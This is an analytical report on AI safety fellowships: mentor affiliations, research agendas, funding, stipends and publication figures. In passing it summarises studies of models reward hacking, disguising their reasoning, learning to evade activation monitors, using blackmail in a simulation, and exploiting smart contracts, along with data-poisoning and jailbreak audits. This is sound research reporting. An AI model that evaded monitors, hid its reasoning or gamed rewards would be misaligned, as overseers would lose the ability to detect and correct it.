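By late August 2025, MATS had confirmed 46 mentors for its winter 2026 cohort. About 21 of them (46%) worked at frontier labs, compared with 36% of the mentors on the summer posters. Three more are hard to classify, including Roger Grosse, who worked at both Anthropic and the University of Toronto. The list was still incomplete, so part of the increase may reflect who replied first.

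The lab mentors were also much more likely to return. Of the 16 who had summer posters, 12 were on the winter list, compared with 9 of the 29 other mentors. MATS's advisors may have rated the lab mentors more highly, or a large team may make it easier to take on fellows twice a year. Returning mentors bring an existing agenda to a new group of fellows, so over several rounds the lab mentors' higher return rate could matter more than the labs' share of any one cohort.

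For later cohorts, MATS's advertisements named organisations without saying how many mentors came from each. MATS told summer 2026 applicants that they might join Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center or LawZero, a nonprofit. For winter 2027, it named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood and the Alignment Research Center. The labs are more prominent in the newer advertisement, but MATS chooses these names to attract applicants, so the lists don't show what share of mentors work at labs.

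### SPAR in spring 2026

Very few of SPAR's mentors work at AI labs. Of the 137 projects that SPAR listed for spring 2026, two have a mentor who lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and none has a mentor who reports being an employee of Anthropic or OpenAI. One mentor is from the UK AI Security Institute. About 58 projects, or 42%, have a mentor with a university affiliation. Most of the rest have mentors who work at nonprofits or small companies, or independently.

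The university mentors range from professors, such as Dawn Song at Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, to doctoral students. Sixteen projects have a mentor who lists MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program as an affiliation. One person may be both a doctoral student and a fellow, so the figures do not add up to 137.

Three people proposed about a tenth of SPAR's projects. Charles Martinet, who works on AI governance in Oxford and at the French nonprofit CeSIA, offered six. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, offered four, as did Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. SPAR has many more projects than MATS, but the number of people who proposed them is smaller than the number of projects.

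LASR Labs appears once in SPAR's list, as an affiliation of the postdoctoral researcher Andrew Draganov. He proposes to study whether attacks that corrupt a model's training data leave recognisable traces inside the model. Percentages would mean little for LASR's own supervisors, because LASR had nine papers in 2025 and one supervisor changing jobs could alter any share by 11 points.

#### Fellows who became mentors

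Nine people who presented posters at MATS in August 2025 were offering 13 projects of their own through SPAR by spring 2026. These projects help show whether former fellows take new directions or continue their mentors' work.

Some mentors proposed projects that directly continued their fellowship research. At MATS, Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz had each worked with Alex Turner of Google DeepMind on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. They generated a model's answers with a normal prompt, then trained the model on those answers as though the prompt had encouraged cheating. The model cheated less afterwards. Azarbal's SPAR project aimed to extend this technique, which the fellows called recontextualization. Gillioz offered a project on inoculation prompting, a closely related method that Anthropic uses in training its models.

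Wen Xing had worked under Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind, studying whether models can disguise their reasoning. That study left open whether a model that hides its reasoning is being deceptive or just following instructions. To test this in a SPAR project, Xing proposed giving models identical instructions to hide something harmless in one case and something harmful in the other. If models obey less often in the harmful case, that would be evidence of alignment and not of a weakness in following instructions. The project belongs to the same agenda as the earlier work but could also cast doubt on it, because it tests whether prompting a model to misbehave is a sound way to study misbehaviour.

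Other mentors moved to new subjects. Tim Hua had worked with Nanda on stopping models from noticing that they are being tested. For SPAR, he proposed studying whether future AI systems might reflect on their values and simplify them into something people don't want. Emil Ryd had worked with Joe Benton of Anthropic on using weak models to supervise stronger ones. He moved to studying how models generalise from small amounts of new training data, and to using jailbreaks to audit models.

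SPAR lists none of these people as lab employees, although several of their research questions grew out of projects that lab employees had supervised a few months earlier. The figure of two lab projects in 137 therefore understates the labs' influence. But former fellows are also free to leave their mentor's subject, and some did so almost immediately.

#### Projects that don't match their mentor's employer

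A mentor's employer can be misleading in other ways too. Elizaveta Tennant listed Google DeepMind, University College London and "Independent" as her affiliations. Her project applied a method from her 2025 conference paper for teaching models moral principles by having them make decisions in games. A count by employer puts the project under a frontier lab, but the description doesn't suggest that the company asked for the work. Gabriel Kulp of RAND, who mentors at both MATS and SPAR, stated that he was acting in a personal capacity and that RAND did not endorse his projects.

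Mentors outside the labs often start from something a lab has done. Song and Sun proposed detecting the internal signs of the harmful behaviour "outlined in Anthropic's agentic misalignment research". Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, offered to stress-test inoculation prompting because Anthropic was using it. Pascal Berrang and Luca Arnaboldi of the University of Birmingham wanted to prove mathematical guarantees about constitutional classifiers, a type of safeguard that Anthropic developed.

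These projects differ in how independent they are. The nonprofit's researchers wanted to find the drawbacks of a lab's method and judge how serious they were, which outsiders may be better placed to do. But the lab's choice of method determined what they spent their time checking.

The project lists don't show who first had an idea. A fellow may have pitched it, or a mentor may have heard it from a colleague at another organisation. The lists also omit projects that mentors considered and dropped.

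### Comparing the topics

Project topics avoid some of these problems because they show what mentors want done, whoever employs them. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and another research programme, AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each project or stream with research themes, including mechanistic interpretability. Garg had spent several months applying for positions in AI safety, mostly without success, and wanted to know where the field was "betting on training the next line of researchers".

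A listed project can usefully be seen as a bet, because the mentor gives up time in the hope that it will work. But the lists are hard to combine, because a MATS stream may contain several full-time projects, while a SPAR entry is a single part-time one. Theme labels also depend on who assigns them. For example, a project on detecting deception from a model's internal activity could be labelled interpretability, control or evaluations.

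The balance between interpretability and governance varies by programme. In spring 2026, SPAR tagged 19 projects "mechanistic interpretability" and 22 "international governance". The previous autumn, SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects, of which over 30 were on policy. At MATS that summer, 11 posters were on interpretability and 8 were on governance of every kind.

#### What Anthropic recommended

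Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* appeared in early 2025, some months before the MATS summer cohort started. The company asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought important, then sorted the answers into broad groups:

- measuring what models can do, and how well aligned they are;
- understanding how models think, including the effects of a model's "persona" and whether its chain of thought is faithful;
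- control, mainly by monitoring a model's outputs or its internal activity;
- scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't reliably judge;
- resistance to deliberate attacks;
- removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and preventing failures among groups of interacting agents.

Anthropic presented this list as a "tasting menu", not a plan of its own work. It wanted to see progress in many of these areas but lacked the capacity to invest in them. Anthropic may have been both asking outsiders to carry out its agenda and admitting that they would have to develop these subjects largely without it, since the team chose the subjects but left most decisions about method to whoever took them up.

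About 52 of the 71 MATS posters fit into these groups if matched loosely. That includes 29 of the 31 posters with lab mentors, but only 23 of the other 40. Most of the difference comes from the governance and security tracks. In the other four tracks, 21 of the 26 posters without a lab mentor also fit, so technical alignment projects mentored from outside the labs were mostly on subjects that Anthropic had recommended.

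That does not mean they got the subjects from Anthropic. Headings such as "understanding model cognition" are broad enough to cover most experiments on language models. The company also drew on existing research, much of it from elsewhere. The list's section on control relies heavily on a 2023 paper in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood, a nonprofit, developed the approach it recommends. 16 of the 17 posters from Google DeepMind's mentors also fit the list, and Anthropic presumably does not set a competitor's agenda.

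Some fellows tested Anthropic's claims. The company thought that monitoring a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works, was promising, partly because they are difficult for the model to control. At MATS, Alex Terre and his mentor, Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind, found that models can learn to evade such monitors, including ones they have not encountered before. Anthropic had already warned that these monitors might fail in unfamiliar conditions.

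#### What the recommendations leave out

About 19 of the MATS posters, including all eight on governance, have no clear counterpart in Anthropic's list. Anthropic asked what technical work "AI developers will find useful" for making future systems safe, so research on how other people might restrain the developers was out of scope.

Such research is common in the fellowships. Brendan Halstead, mentored by Eli Lifland at MATS, built a model to estimate how long the parties to a treaty pausing AI development could trust it to last. MIRI's technical governance team offered six SPAR projects, including one on monitoring chip production during a halt in AI development and another on detecting whether a computer is secretly training a model. These are the clearest cases of problems that came from outside the labs' agenda, but they are mostly policy research, so they are weak evidence about who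 directs the experimental work.

Agent foundations is missing from the list too. Sandy Tanwisuth, supervised by Ngo, worked on how a system can simplify its picture of the world while tracking how confident it should be in a decision, so that it can abstain when appropriate. At SPAR, Paul Rapoport wanted to build a learning agent based on infrabayesianism, a theory of how to act when one can't assign precise probabilities to everything that might happen. The agent was meant to make the best choices in problems where someone else has already predicted what it will do. The area did have some lab involvement, as Michael Dennis of Google DeepMind supervised a poster on agents that plan without always maximising expected value.

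The projects partly cover cooperation between agents. Anthropic recommended research on rules and incentives for groups of AI agents, because agents that are each well aligned may still coordinate badly, and suggested drawing on game theory. Several MATS posters fit that recommendation. One project, supervised by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, measured how stronger models exploit weaker ones in negotiations. Another, by Tim Chan and his mentor, Ward, went well beyond the recommendation by studying whether models that can't communicate can predict each other well enough to cooperate anyway.

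Anthropic may have been interested in subjects that are missing from the list. Keri Warr, who works on security at the company, supervised a MATS project on preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Alignment Science team had no reason to include that in a list of alignment problems. The list also omits the welfare of AI systems, the subject of six SPAR projects, but MATS offered model welfare as one of the areas in the megastream.

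#### A change of direction in interpretability

Priorities at the labs also change, and these changes can reach the fellowships quickly, as they did in interpretability. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) announced that over the previous year Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would instead start from obstacles to safe advanced AI and use whatever method worked. Nanda, who leads the team, wrote the paper with his colleague Arthur Conmy and others. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page describes his stream in similar terms, with fellows free to examine a model's internals or simply read its chain of thought.

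The posters from summer 2025 already reflected this. Two of Nanda's fellows altered a model's internal activity so that the model would behave during a test as it would in normal use. A fellow of Conmy's looked for biases in reward models, which score other models' answers during training, using fairly simple tools built from language models. Fellows were using the new approach while the team was still adopting it, and this required no change to MATS's rules.

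Anthropic's interpretability team later made a similar move. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model never puts into words.

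SPAR's mentors went in different directions after Google DeepMind's announcement. In spring 2026, Rick Goldstein, an independent researcher, was still offering a detailed study of single-layer networks. Dmitry Manning-Coe, of MATS and the University of Illinois, proposed new tools for breaking down the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate one part of a text to another. Neither needed a lab's approval to continue this agenda, though lab teams had done much to build it before moving on.

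## Funding records: who pays for fellows, compute and model access

Through SPAR, Goldstein and Manning-Coe could find mentees for a kind of interpretability research that the labs' own teams had moved away from. SPAR's organiser, Kairos, relies on Coefficient Giving for funding. Coefficient Giving is also by far the largest donor to MATS. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their own fellowships.

### The largest donor to the independent programmes

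Coefficient Giving advises wealthy donors and directs their money to grantees. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

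The table below adds up the cash donations listed on MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, which starts in 2024, when MATS became an independent charity. It combines donations from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving.

| Donor to MATS | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4.04 million (65%) | $20.01 million (96%) |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $1.50 million (24%) | $0.45 million (2%) |
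| All others | $0.71 million (11%) | $0.43 million (2%) |
| **Total** | **$6.25 million** | **$20.89 million** |

MATS's cash income more than tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving accounted for all of the growth, since the other donors together gave less than before. Its 65% share for 2024 may be an underestimate, because BERI had been MATS's legal sponsor and some of the money BERI handed over may have been older gifts from others. The smaller donors in 2025 included the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($289,000) and the Cooperative AI Foundation (about $68,000).

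More than half of MATS's 2025 funding came from a single grant of $23,648,000 over two years, recommended in May 2025, according to the funder's description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. MATS's own list supports that figure, as it includes a July 2025 payment $20 short of half the grant. Coefficient Giving sent a further $3.6 million that September. Two March 2025 grants totalling $2,321,550 paid for extensions for the winter 2024–25 cohort, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*.

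The two-year grant was for "general support", so MATS can spend it on the organisation as a whole and doesn't have to favour any research topic. It came from the team that tries to get more people into the field, not the one that funds technical research. Coefficient Giving therefore seems to have had less influence over which MATS streams exist than over how many fellows MATS can take. But MATS would find it very hard to replace a donor that supplies 96% of its cash, so it has an obvious reason to keep to work that donor values.

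Berger disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. The two-year grant was made before her appointment, but a renewal might come after it.

Kairos received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, about twice the MATS grant. The money covers university groups, workshops and an incubator for new organisations as well as SPAR, so dividing it by the number of SPAR mentees would give a misleading cost per mentee. Open Philanthropy had earlier granted Kairos $886,285 to support AI safety groups. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and expected to have 18 by the end of the year. It also decided to be less strict about limiting SPAR's compute costs, which should let mentees run larger experiments.

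The London programmes have received smaller sums from the same source. Open Philanthropy recommended £230,010 for LASR's fellowship, enough for about 21 stipends at the £11,000 that LASR has offered for 13 weeks. In March 2025 it recommended £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) for the office where LASR and Pivotal place their fellows, according to *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. That grant benefits Pivotal's fellows even if another funder pays their stipends.

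### Whether the money favours applied research

In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd wrote that the mainstream funders of technical safety research had moved away from agent foundations and interpretability, and towards applied work or basic research useful for governance, such as evaluations. This was one reason he believed his $25,000 would still be useful to PIBBSS, which already had a large budget.

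Berger later wrote, though not in answer to Kidd, that by early 2025 more capable models had made experimental safety research more tractable. His organisation, Coefficient Giving, concluded that the main constraint on progress was now a lack of funding and talent rather than a lack of useful research paradigms. Its technical team invited proposals on several priority directions, and its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants.

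A funder who thinks the field already has enough good paradigms will want more people to work within them, whom Kidd calls Iterators. One who thinks the paradigms are inadequate will look for Connectors and give them more time. MATS's way of selecting fellows suits the first view much better. Coefficient Giving didn't need to tell MATS what to study in order to favour Iterators.

It still funds theory. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1,686,290 for the PIBBSS summer fellowship in April 2025, 67 times what Kidd gave. A month later, the University of Texas at Austin received $1,650,000 for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. But the Texas grant was only about 1% of the technical team's giving in 2025, and the PIBBSS grant was less than a tenth of what MATS received that year. Kidd was right about the direction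 of the change if these grants are typical, but PIBBSS depended less on donors like him than his argument suggested.

Berger warned against a funder thinking it has all the answers and fitting grantees into its own vision, "almost like subcontractors". Coefficient Giving's relationship with Kairos comes closer to this than its relationship with MATS, because Kairos credited the funder with "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its expansion. But the strategy Kairos described covered hiring, events and new organisations, and SPAR's mentors still wrote the projects.

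### The cost of one fellow

Anthropic pays its fellows much more than MATS does. It advertised $2,100 a week for its October 2025 cohort. By 2026, it was offering $3,850 a week (about $200,000 a year) and about $15,000 a month for compute. It kept the same compute budget for the cohort starting in January 2027.

For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for compute, and free housing and food. Constellation pays Astra fellows $8,400 a month and gives those doing empirical research about $15,000 a month for compute.

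| Programme | Stipend for the term | Compute for the term | Total | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 4 months | $67,000 | $60,000 | $127,000 | $32,000 |
| Astra, 5 months | $42,000 | $75,000 | $117,000 | $23,000 |
| MATS, 10–12 weeks | $19,200 | $24,000 | $43,200 | $16,000–19,000 |

These totals leave out staff, offices, travel, mentors' time and any benefits. They also leave out MATS's housing and meals, which narrow the gap with Anthropic, especially for someone who would otherwise rent in Berkeley for three months. Fellows may also spend less than their compute budget, since some projects need little more than a few thousand calls to a commercial model.

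When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, Kidd gave a lower figure of $40,800 for each additional fellow. The winter 2027 stipend and compute budget together exceed that even without housing, so either costs have risen or MATS expects many fellows to leave part of their compute money unspent. The average cost per fellow is higher than the cost of adding one. Donations to MATS in 2025 come to roughly $100,000 for each of that year's 200 or so fellows, but that money also had to cover staff, offices and extensions, and MATS may have saved some of it.

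The difference in stipends could affect who works on which problems. Someone with offers from both programmes would earn more than twice as much a week at Anthropic, where every project has to fit the company's priorities. The independent programmes might lose some of their strongest applicants even if no lab interferes with them. The nonprofits have largely kept up on compute, however. Astra's monthly budget is the same as Anthropic's, and MATS's works out at about $9,000 to $10,000 a month.

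### Questions that outsiders can and cannot study

Anthropic's fellows mostly use tools that other researchers can also use. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that they would use "external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public interfaces. In 2026 it wrote that they would "primarily" use such infrastructure, which allows exceptions. OpenAI's fellows have no internal access but get API credits and "other resources as appropriate".

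This is enough for a wide range of experiments. Besides running simulations like the email experiment, fellows can use a public interface to try to break a commercial model's safeguards or check whether one model notices when another cheats. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, they can also retrain the model, plant a flaw in it, or record its internal activity while it works.

Limited model access makes surprising results hard to explain. Suppose a fellow finds that a commercial model uses blackmail in a simulated company. She can change the scenario to see what triggers the behaviour, but she can't look inside the model to check whether it represented the company as fictional. Nor can she trace the behaviour back through training, which would require the training data, the reward signals and intermediate versions of the model. She could study a similar flaw planted in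 an open model, but a small model with a planted flaw may work differently from a large one that acquired the flaw by accident.

Fellows without internal access also can't observe how a lab's agents behave on the company's own computers, or easily test whether a training method that works on a small model still works at the largest scale. Only a few companies can run that test, and $15,000 a month is far too little to pay for it.

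Outsiders can start many lines of research that only a lab can finish, so labs have influence over the follow-up even when they had nothing to do with the original question. But exclusive access doesn't seem to be the labs' main source of influence over fellows, since for most projects Anthropic's own fellows don't appear to have much better access than those at MATS. The Anthropic fellows' main advantage is probably a mentor who has seen the lab's unpublished results and knows which questions are worth asking.

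Labs have donated some model access to MATS. Anthropic gave API credits worth an estimated $35,000 in late 2024, Google gave an award worth about $100,000 in November 2025, and OpenAI gave subscriptions to ChatGPT Pro and its coding agent, Codex, worth about $120,000 in March 2026. Thinking Machines, another AI company, gave research grants in the form of compute. By comparison, 100 fellows with $24,000 each would have $2.4 million to spend on compute, so MATS could manage without the gifts. Some of the philanthropic money for compute presumably goes to the labs, because fellows have to pay to test commercial models.

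### Employment, publication and ownership

When Anthropic launched its programme, it wrote that fellows would "not be officially employed" by the company. According to the 2025 advertisement, a "third-party talent partner" would hire them, and they might receive benefits through it, including medical insurance and a retirement plan. In 2026 Constellation was managing the applications and interviews. OpenAI directs questions about its fellowship applications to a Constellation address.

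The fellows' legal employer is not Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that their research is independent. Anthropic still pays for the work and provides the mentors. It also lists interest in a full-time job at the company among the signs that an applicant would be a good fit. A fellow who hopes for such a job has a reason to care what Anthropic thinks of a project.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want results to be public. But neither Anthropic's two advertisements nor OpenAI's announcement includes a clause on who must approve a paper before publication or who owns the code and results. Such terms usually belong in a contract, so the labs may still have them, but applicants can't tell in advance whether a lab could delay a paper it disliked.

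MATS publishes its bylaws, its conflict-of-interest policy and its whistleblower policy. Its promise about "intellectual ownership" was for residents.

### The donors' ties to frontier labs

Coefficient Giving's main donors have had close ties to two labs, so philanthropic funding does not necessarily make fellows more independent of the labs.

The first was OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which received $30 million from Good Ventures over three years from 2017, according to a news story that Newsio republished. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it wanted to play a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had since hired him. He led development of the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy published in February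 2026, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

The tie to Anthropic is also financial, because two of MATS's donors in 2025 were funded by early investors in the company. One investor was Moskovitz, and the other was Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he thought Moskovitz's was similar. He hesitated before investing in Anthropic, partly because it might look like approval of the company, but later saw no clear sign that refusing would have led to a better outcome.

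It is harder to show that these investments affected the choice of research. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might avoid paying for work that could slow the company down. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which quotes her, discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's primary funder.

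A funder could refuse to support a campaign for many other reasons, such as believing it won't work. The fellowships provide some evidence against Elmore's explanation, at least for research. MATS was receiving nearly all its money from Coefficient Giving when Halstead modelled a treaty to pause AI development. If Moskovitz's investment made such subjects unacceptable, MATS would probably have been reluctant to support them. Coefficient Giving may, however, tolerate research on restraining AI companies but be less willing to support people who campaign for it.

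Shared beliefs may matter more than shareholdings. Many people at Coefficient Giving, the safety nonprofits and Anthropic come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money, and they may favour the same research even when they have no financial interest in it. Coefficient Giving acknowledged part of this problem in October 2025, shortly before it changed its name, when it said it provided "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to help correct its blind spots.

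### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Many of those other donors may turn out to work at Anthropic. The company's valuation reached $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation.

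Even one-thousandth of the founders' pledge would transform the fellowships: it is $112 million, more than five times MATS's cash income in 2025. But the amounts are very uncertain. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledges are also "voluntary, revocable", according to a description quoted by Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Canelakes also reported that Anthropic matches employees' gifts at up to three to one. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

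Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees are socially close to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it had been stricter in practice. Fellows also test a company's models and criticise its methods, so gifts from its staff to fellowships would create the same conflict of interest, though a milder one because fellowships don't certify that the company is safe.

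More donors would make MATS less dependent on Moskovitz's fortune, but if most of the new donors held Anthropic shares, it would depend more on the success of one lab. So far, MATS has listed no cash gift from a frontier lab or from anyone it identifies as a lab employee. It may still have received such gifts indirectly, since $94,000 of its funding in 2024 and 2025 came through Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable, whose accounts let people donate without being named. A lab employee could also give through Coefficient Giving.

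## Self-reported outcomes: publications and careers

Donors choosing between fellowships have to rely mostly on figures the programmes publish about themselves, chiefly how many papers their fellows write and how many alumni stay in the field. Papers and jobs also affect who sets the research agenda, because other researchers usually learn about a fellow's question from a paper, and a fellow who can't find a suitable job afterwards will probably have to drop the question.

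### MATS's publication totals

At the start of 2026, while recruiting for that summer, MATS credited its 446 fellows with more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations, and reported an h-index of 37. By the autumn, it reported more than 215 publications, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59.

An organisation's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its publications have at least h citations each. MATS's h-index of 59 therefore means that it had 59 publications with at least 59 citations each, but not 60 with at least 60. A paper with 2,000 citations adds no more to the index than one with 70. The index can also keep rising after an organisation stops publishing, because its existing papers can still gain citations.

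Between the two reports, publications grew by about 43% and citations by about 130%. Most of the extra citations probably went to papers that MATS had already counted at the start of the year, because newer papers have had little time to attract citations.

The most cited papers account for a large share of the total citations. The 156 or so publications outside the top 59 can have at most 59 citations each, or about 9,200 altogether, so the top 59 must have at least 7,800. Their actual share is probably much larger, since many of the other publications are only months old. If those others average ten citations each, the top 59 account for about nine-tenths of the total.

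Several of the papers that MATS features most prominently date from 2023, when the programme was much smaller. They include *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which is about why models tell users what they want to hear. The citation total is good evidence that some MATS research has been influential, but it is weak evidence about the work of fellows who have joined since 2025.

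The publication count also credits MATS with papers that were mostly other people's work. The sycophancy paper has 19 authors, one of whom, Meg Tong, MATS identifies as a fellow. Another featured paper, on steering a model by altering its internal activity, has seven authors, three of whom MATS identifies as fellows. Each paper counts as one publication. If credit were divided equally among authors, MATS would get a nineteenth of the first paper and three-sevenths of the second. This correction would be crude, since a fellow may do most of the experiments on a paper with many senior authors, but it would greatly change the total.

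"Publication" is a broad term too. MATS's list includes an essay on how to distribute wealth once human labour is no longer needed. In a 2024 survey of its alumni, MATS found that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, and that the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. Alignment researchers read the forum closely, so these posts can influence the field, but they aren't peer reviewed.

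#### How many fellows publish

MATS's 2026 internal analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, has figures for individual cohorts. The table below combines people who left after the main programme with those who stayed for an extension. MATS assigned repeat participants to their latest cohort.

| MATS cohort | Alumni tracked | At least one publication | Average citations per person |
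|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 51 | 33 (65%) | 44 |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 57 (76%) | 35 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 56 (77%) | 16 |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 2 |

The winter 2026 fellows had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for the summer 2024 cohort, so their low figures don't mean they were worse. The fairest comparison is between the three oldest cohorts, in which between two-thirds and three-quarters of alumni had published something, though most had published little. MATS separately tracked those who left and those who stayed for an extension, and each group's median in these cohorts was between one and three publications.

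MATS fellows who stayed for an extension were more likely to publish. Excluding the winter 2026 cohort, 134 of the 179 who stayed (75%) had a publication, compared with 69 of the 116 who did not (59%). The extra months probably helped, but MATS chooses whom to extend partly on the strength of their research, so it would expect a gap even if the extension had no effect.

MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension and found that 75% of the fellows had released a result (a paper, a forum post or a body of code). Conferences had accepted 57% of these results. If each of those fellows released one result, about 43% of all the fellows had work accepted at a conference.

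### Publication rates at Anthropic and LASR

When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it hoped every fellow would produce a paper as first or joint first author. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reported that more than 80% of the first cohort produced papers. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was reporting that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows had published work from their fellowship.

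Anthropic's advertisements differ on whom the 80% covered. In one that closed in January 2026, Anthropic attributed the figure to "our previous cohorts". In a later version, which the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* reproduces, Anthropic attributed it to "one of our earlier cohorts". If Built In is right, the figure described roughly 10 to 15 people, so one person more or less would change it by 7 to 10 points.

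The fall to 65% may mean very little, because some of the 200 had probably finished too recently to publish, and perhaps some had not finished at all. The programme may also have become less selective or less productive as it grew, but nobody can tell unless Anthropic releases publication rates by cohort. Even at the lower rate, at least 130 fellows had published, about ten times the size of the first cohort.

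LASR Labs reported conference acceptances, a stricter measure because reviewers with no stake in the programme decide them. It said that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted 50% of LASR's spring 2025 papers and chose one for an oral presentation, which few accepted papers get. But LASR produced only nine papers in all of 2025, so the 50% was at most four papers and probably two. Acceptance shows that reviewers found the work sound and interesting as machine learning, though they had no particular reason to judge whether it would make AI safer.

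### Papers that two programmes count

Adding these figures up would overstate how much research the fellowships have produced, because some papers belong to more than one programme.

Anthropic has written that Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test how other models behave, was "developed as part of our Anthropic Fellows program". But Petri also appears among the summer 2025 MATS posters, as the work of Kai Fronsdal, with Stephen McAleer of Anthropic as mentor. MATS lists the Petri paper, by Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues, among its publications and names Isha Gupta, the second of eight authors, as the only MATS fellow. Gupta's poster at the August symposium was about a different tool, bloom.

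MATS's short profile *Kai Fronsdal* lists him in the summer 2024 programme with another mentor. It also says that he published Petri at Anthropic and that MATS is not sure whether he works there. MATS's records are therefore inconsistent about which author makes Petri a MATS paper, but in every version at least one author had been a fellow.

The second example is a study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues of whether AI agents can steal money by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, the programs that handle transactions on a blockchain. A note in the article gives the affiliation of its two lead authors, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, as "MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program", and the article later describes MATS as the programme that hosted them both. However, MATS lists only Xiao as a fellow in its own entry for the study.

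The two organisations also credit different mentors. MATS listed Alan Chan, who worked at a nonprofit, as Xiao's mentor, while Anthropic names Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng. All three mentors co-wrote the paper. Someone counting projects by the mentor's employer would therefore put this study under a nonprofit using MATS's list and under a frontier lab using Anthropic's.

Both programmes can reasonably claim these papers. MATS may have found and housed a fellow whom Anthropic then supervised, and the work might not have happened without both. But if a donor divides MATS's budget by all of MATS's papers, and Anthropic does the same for its own programme, both will underestimate the cost per paper because each calculation leaves out what the other programme spent.

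The totals also use different units, since MATS counts publications and Anthropic counts fellows who have published. A paper by three fellows would add one to MATS's total and three to Anthropic's. The published figures can't be converted into a count of distinct papers. That would require merging the lists, removing duplicates and recording which programme each author was on at the time.

Career figures can also count the same person twice, since people can be alumni of two programmes. Alex Cloud, the first-named author of the subliminal learning study from Anthropic's programme, also appears as a fellow in MATS's publication list. If he stays in the field, both programmes can count him as a success.

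### Where alumni work

Anthropic hires many of its own fellows. In the advertisement that closed in January 2026, it reported that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, presumably from Anthropic. By autumn it was instead reporting that over 35% of past fellows had joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety. Some people turn offers down, so the hiring rate may not have fallen. If nearly all of the roughly 200 fellows had finished by then, about 70 had joined the company.

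The independent programmes mostly report the share of alumni who stay in the field, regardless of employer. Around the beginning of 2026, MATS put this at 80% for alumni who had graduated before 2025. Later that year, it reported 75% for everyone who had graduated before 2026. About 200 fellows took part in 2025, so if the rate for earlier alumni was still 80%, the rate for the 2025 cohorts would be about 70%. The 2025 fellows had also had less time to find a job. LASR reported the highest figure, 90% of alumni from previous cohorts.

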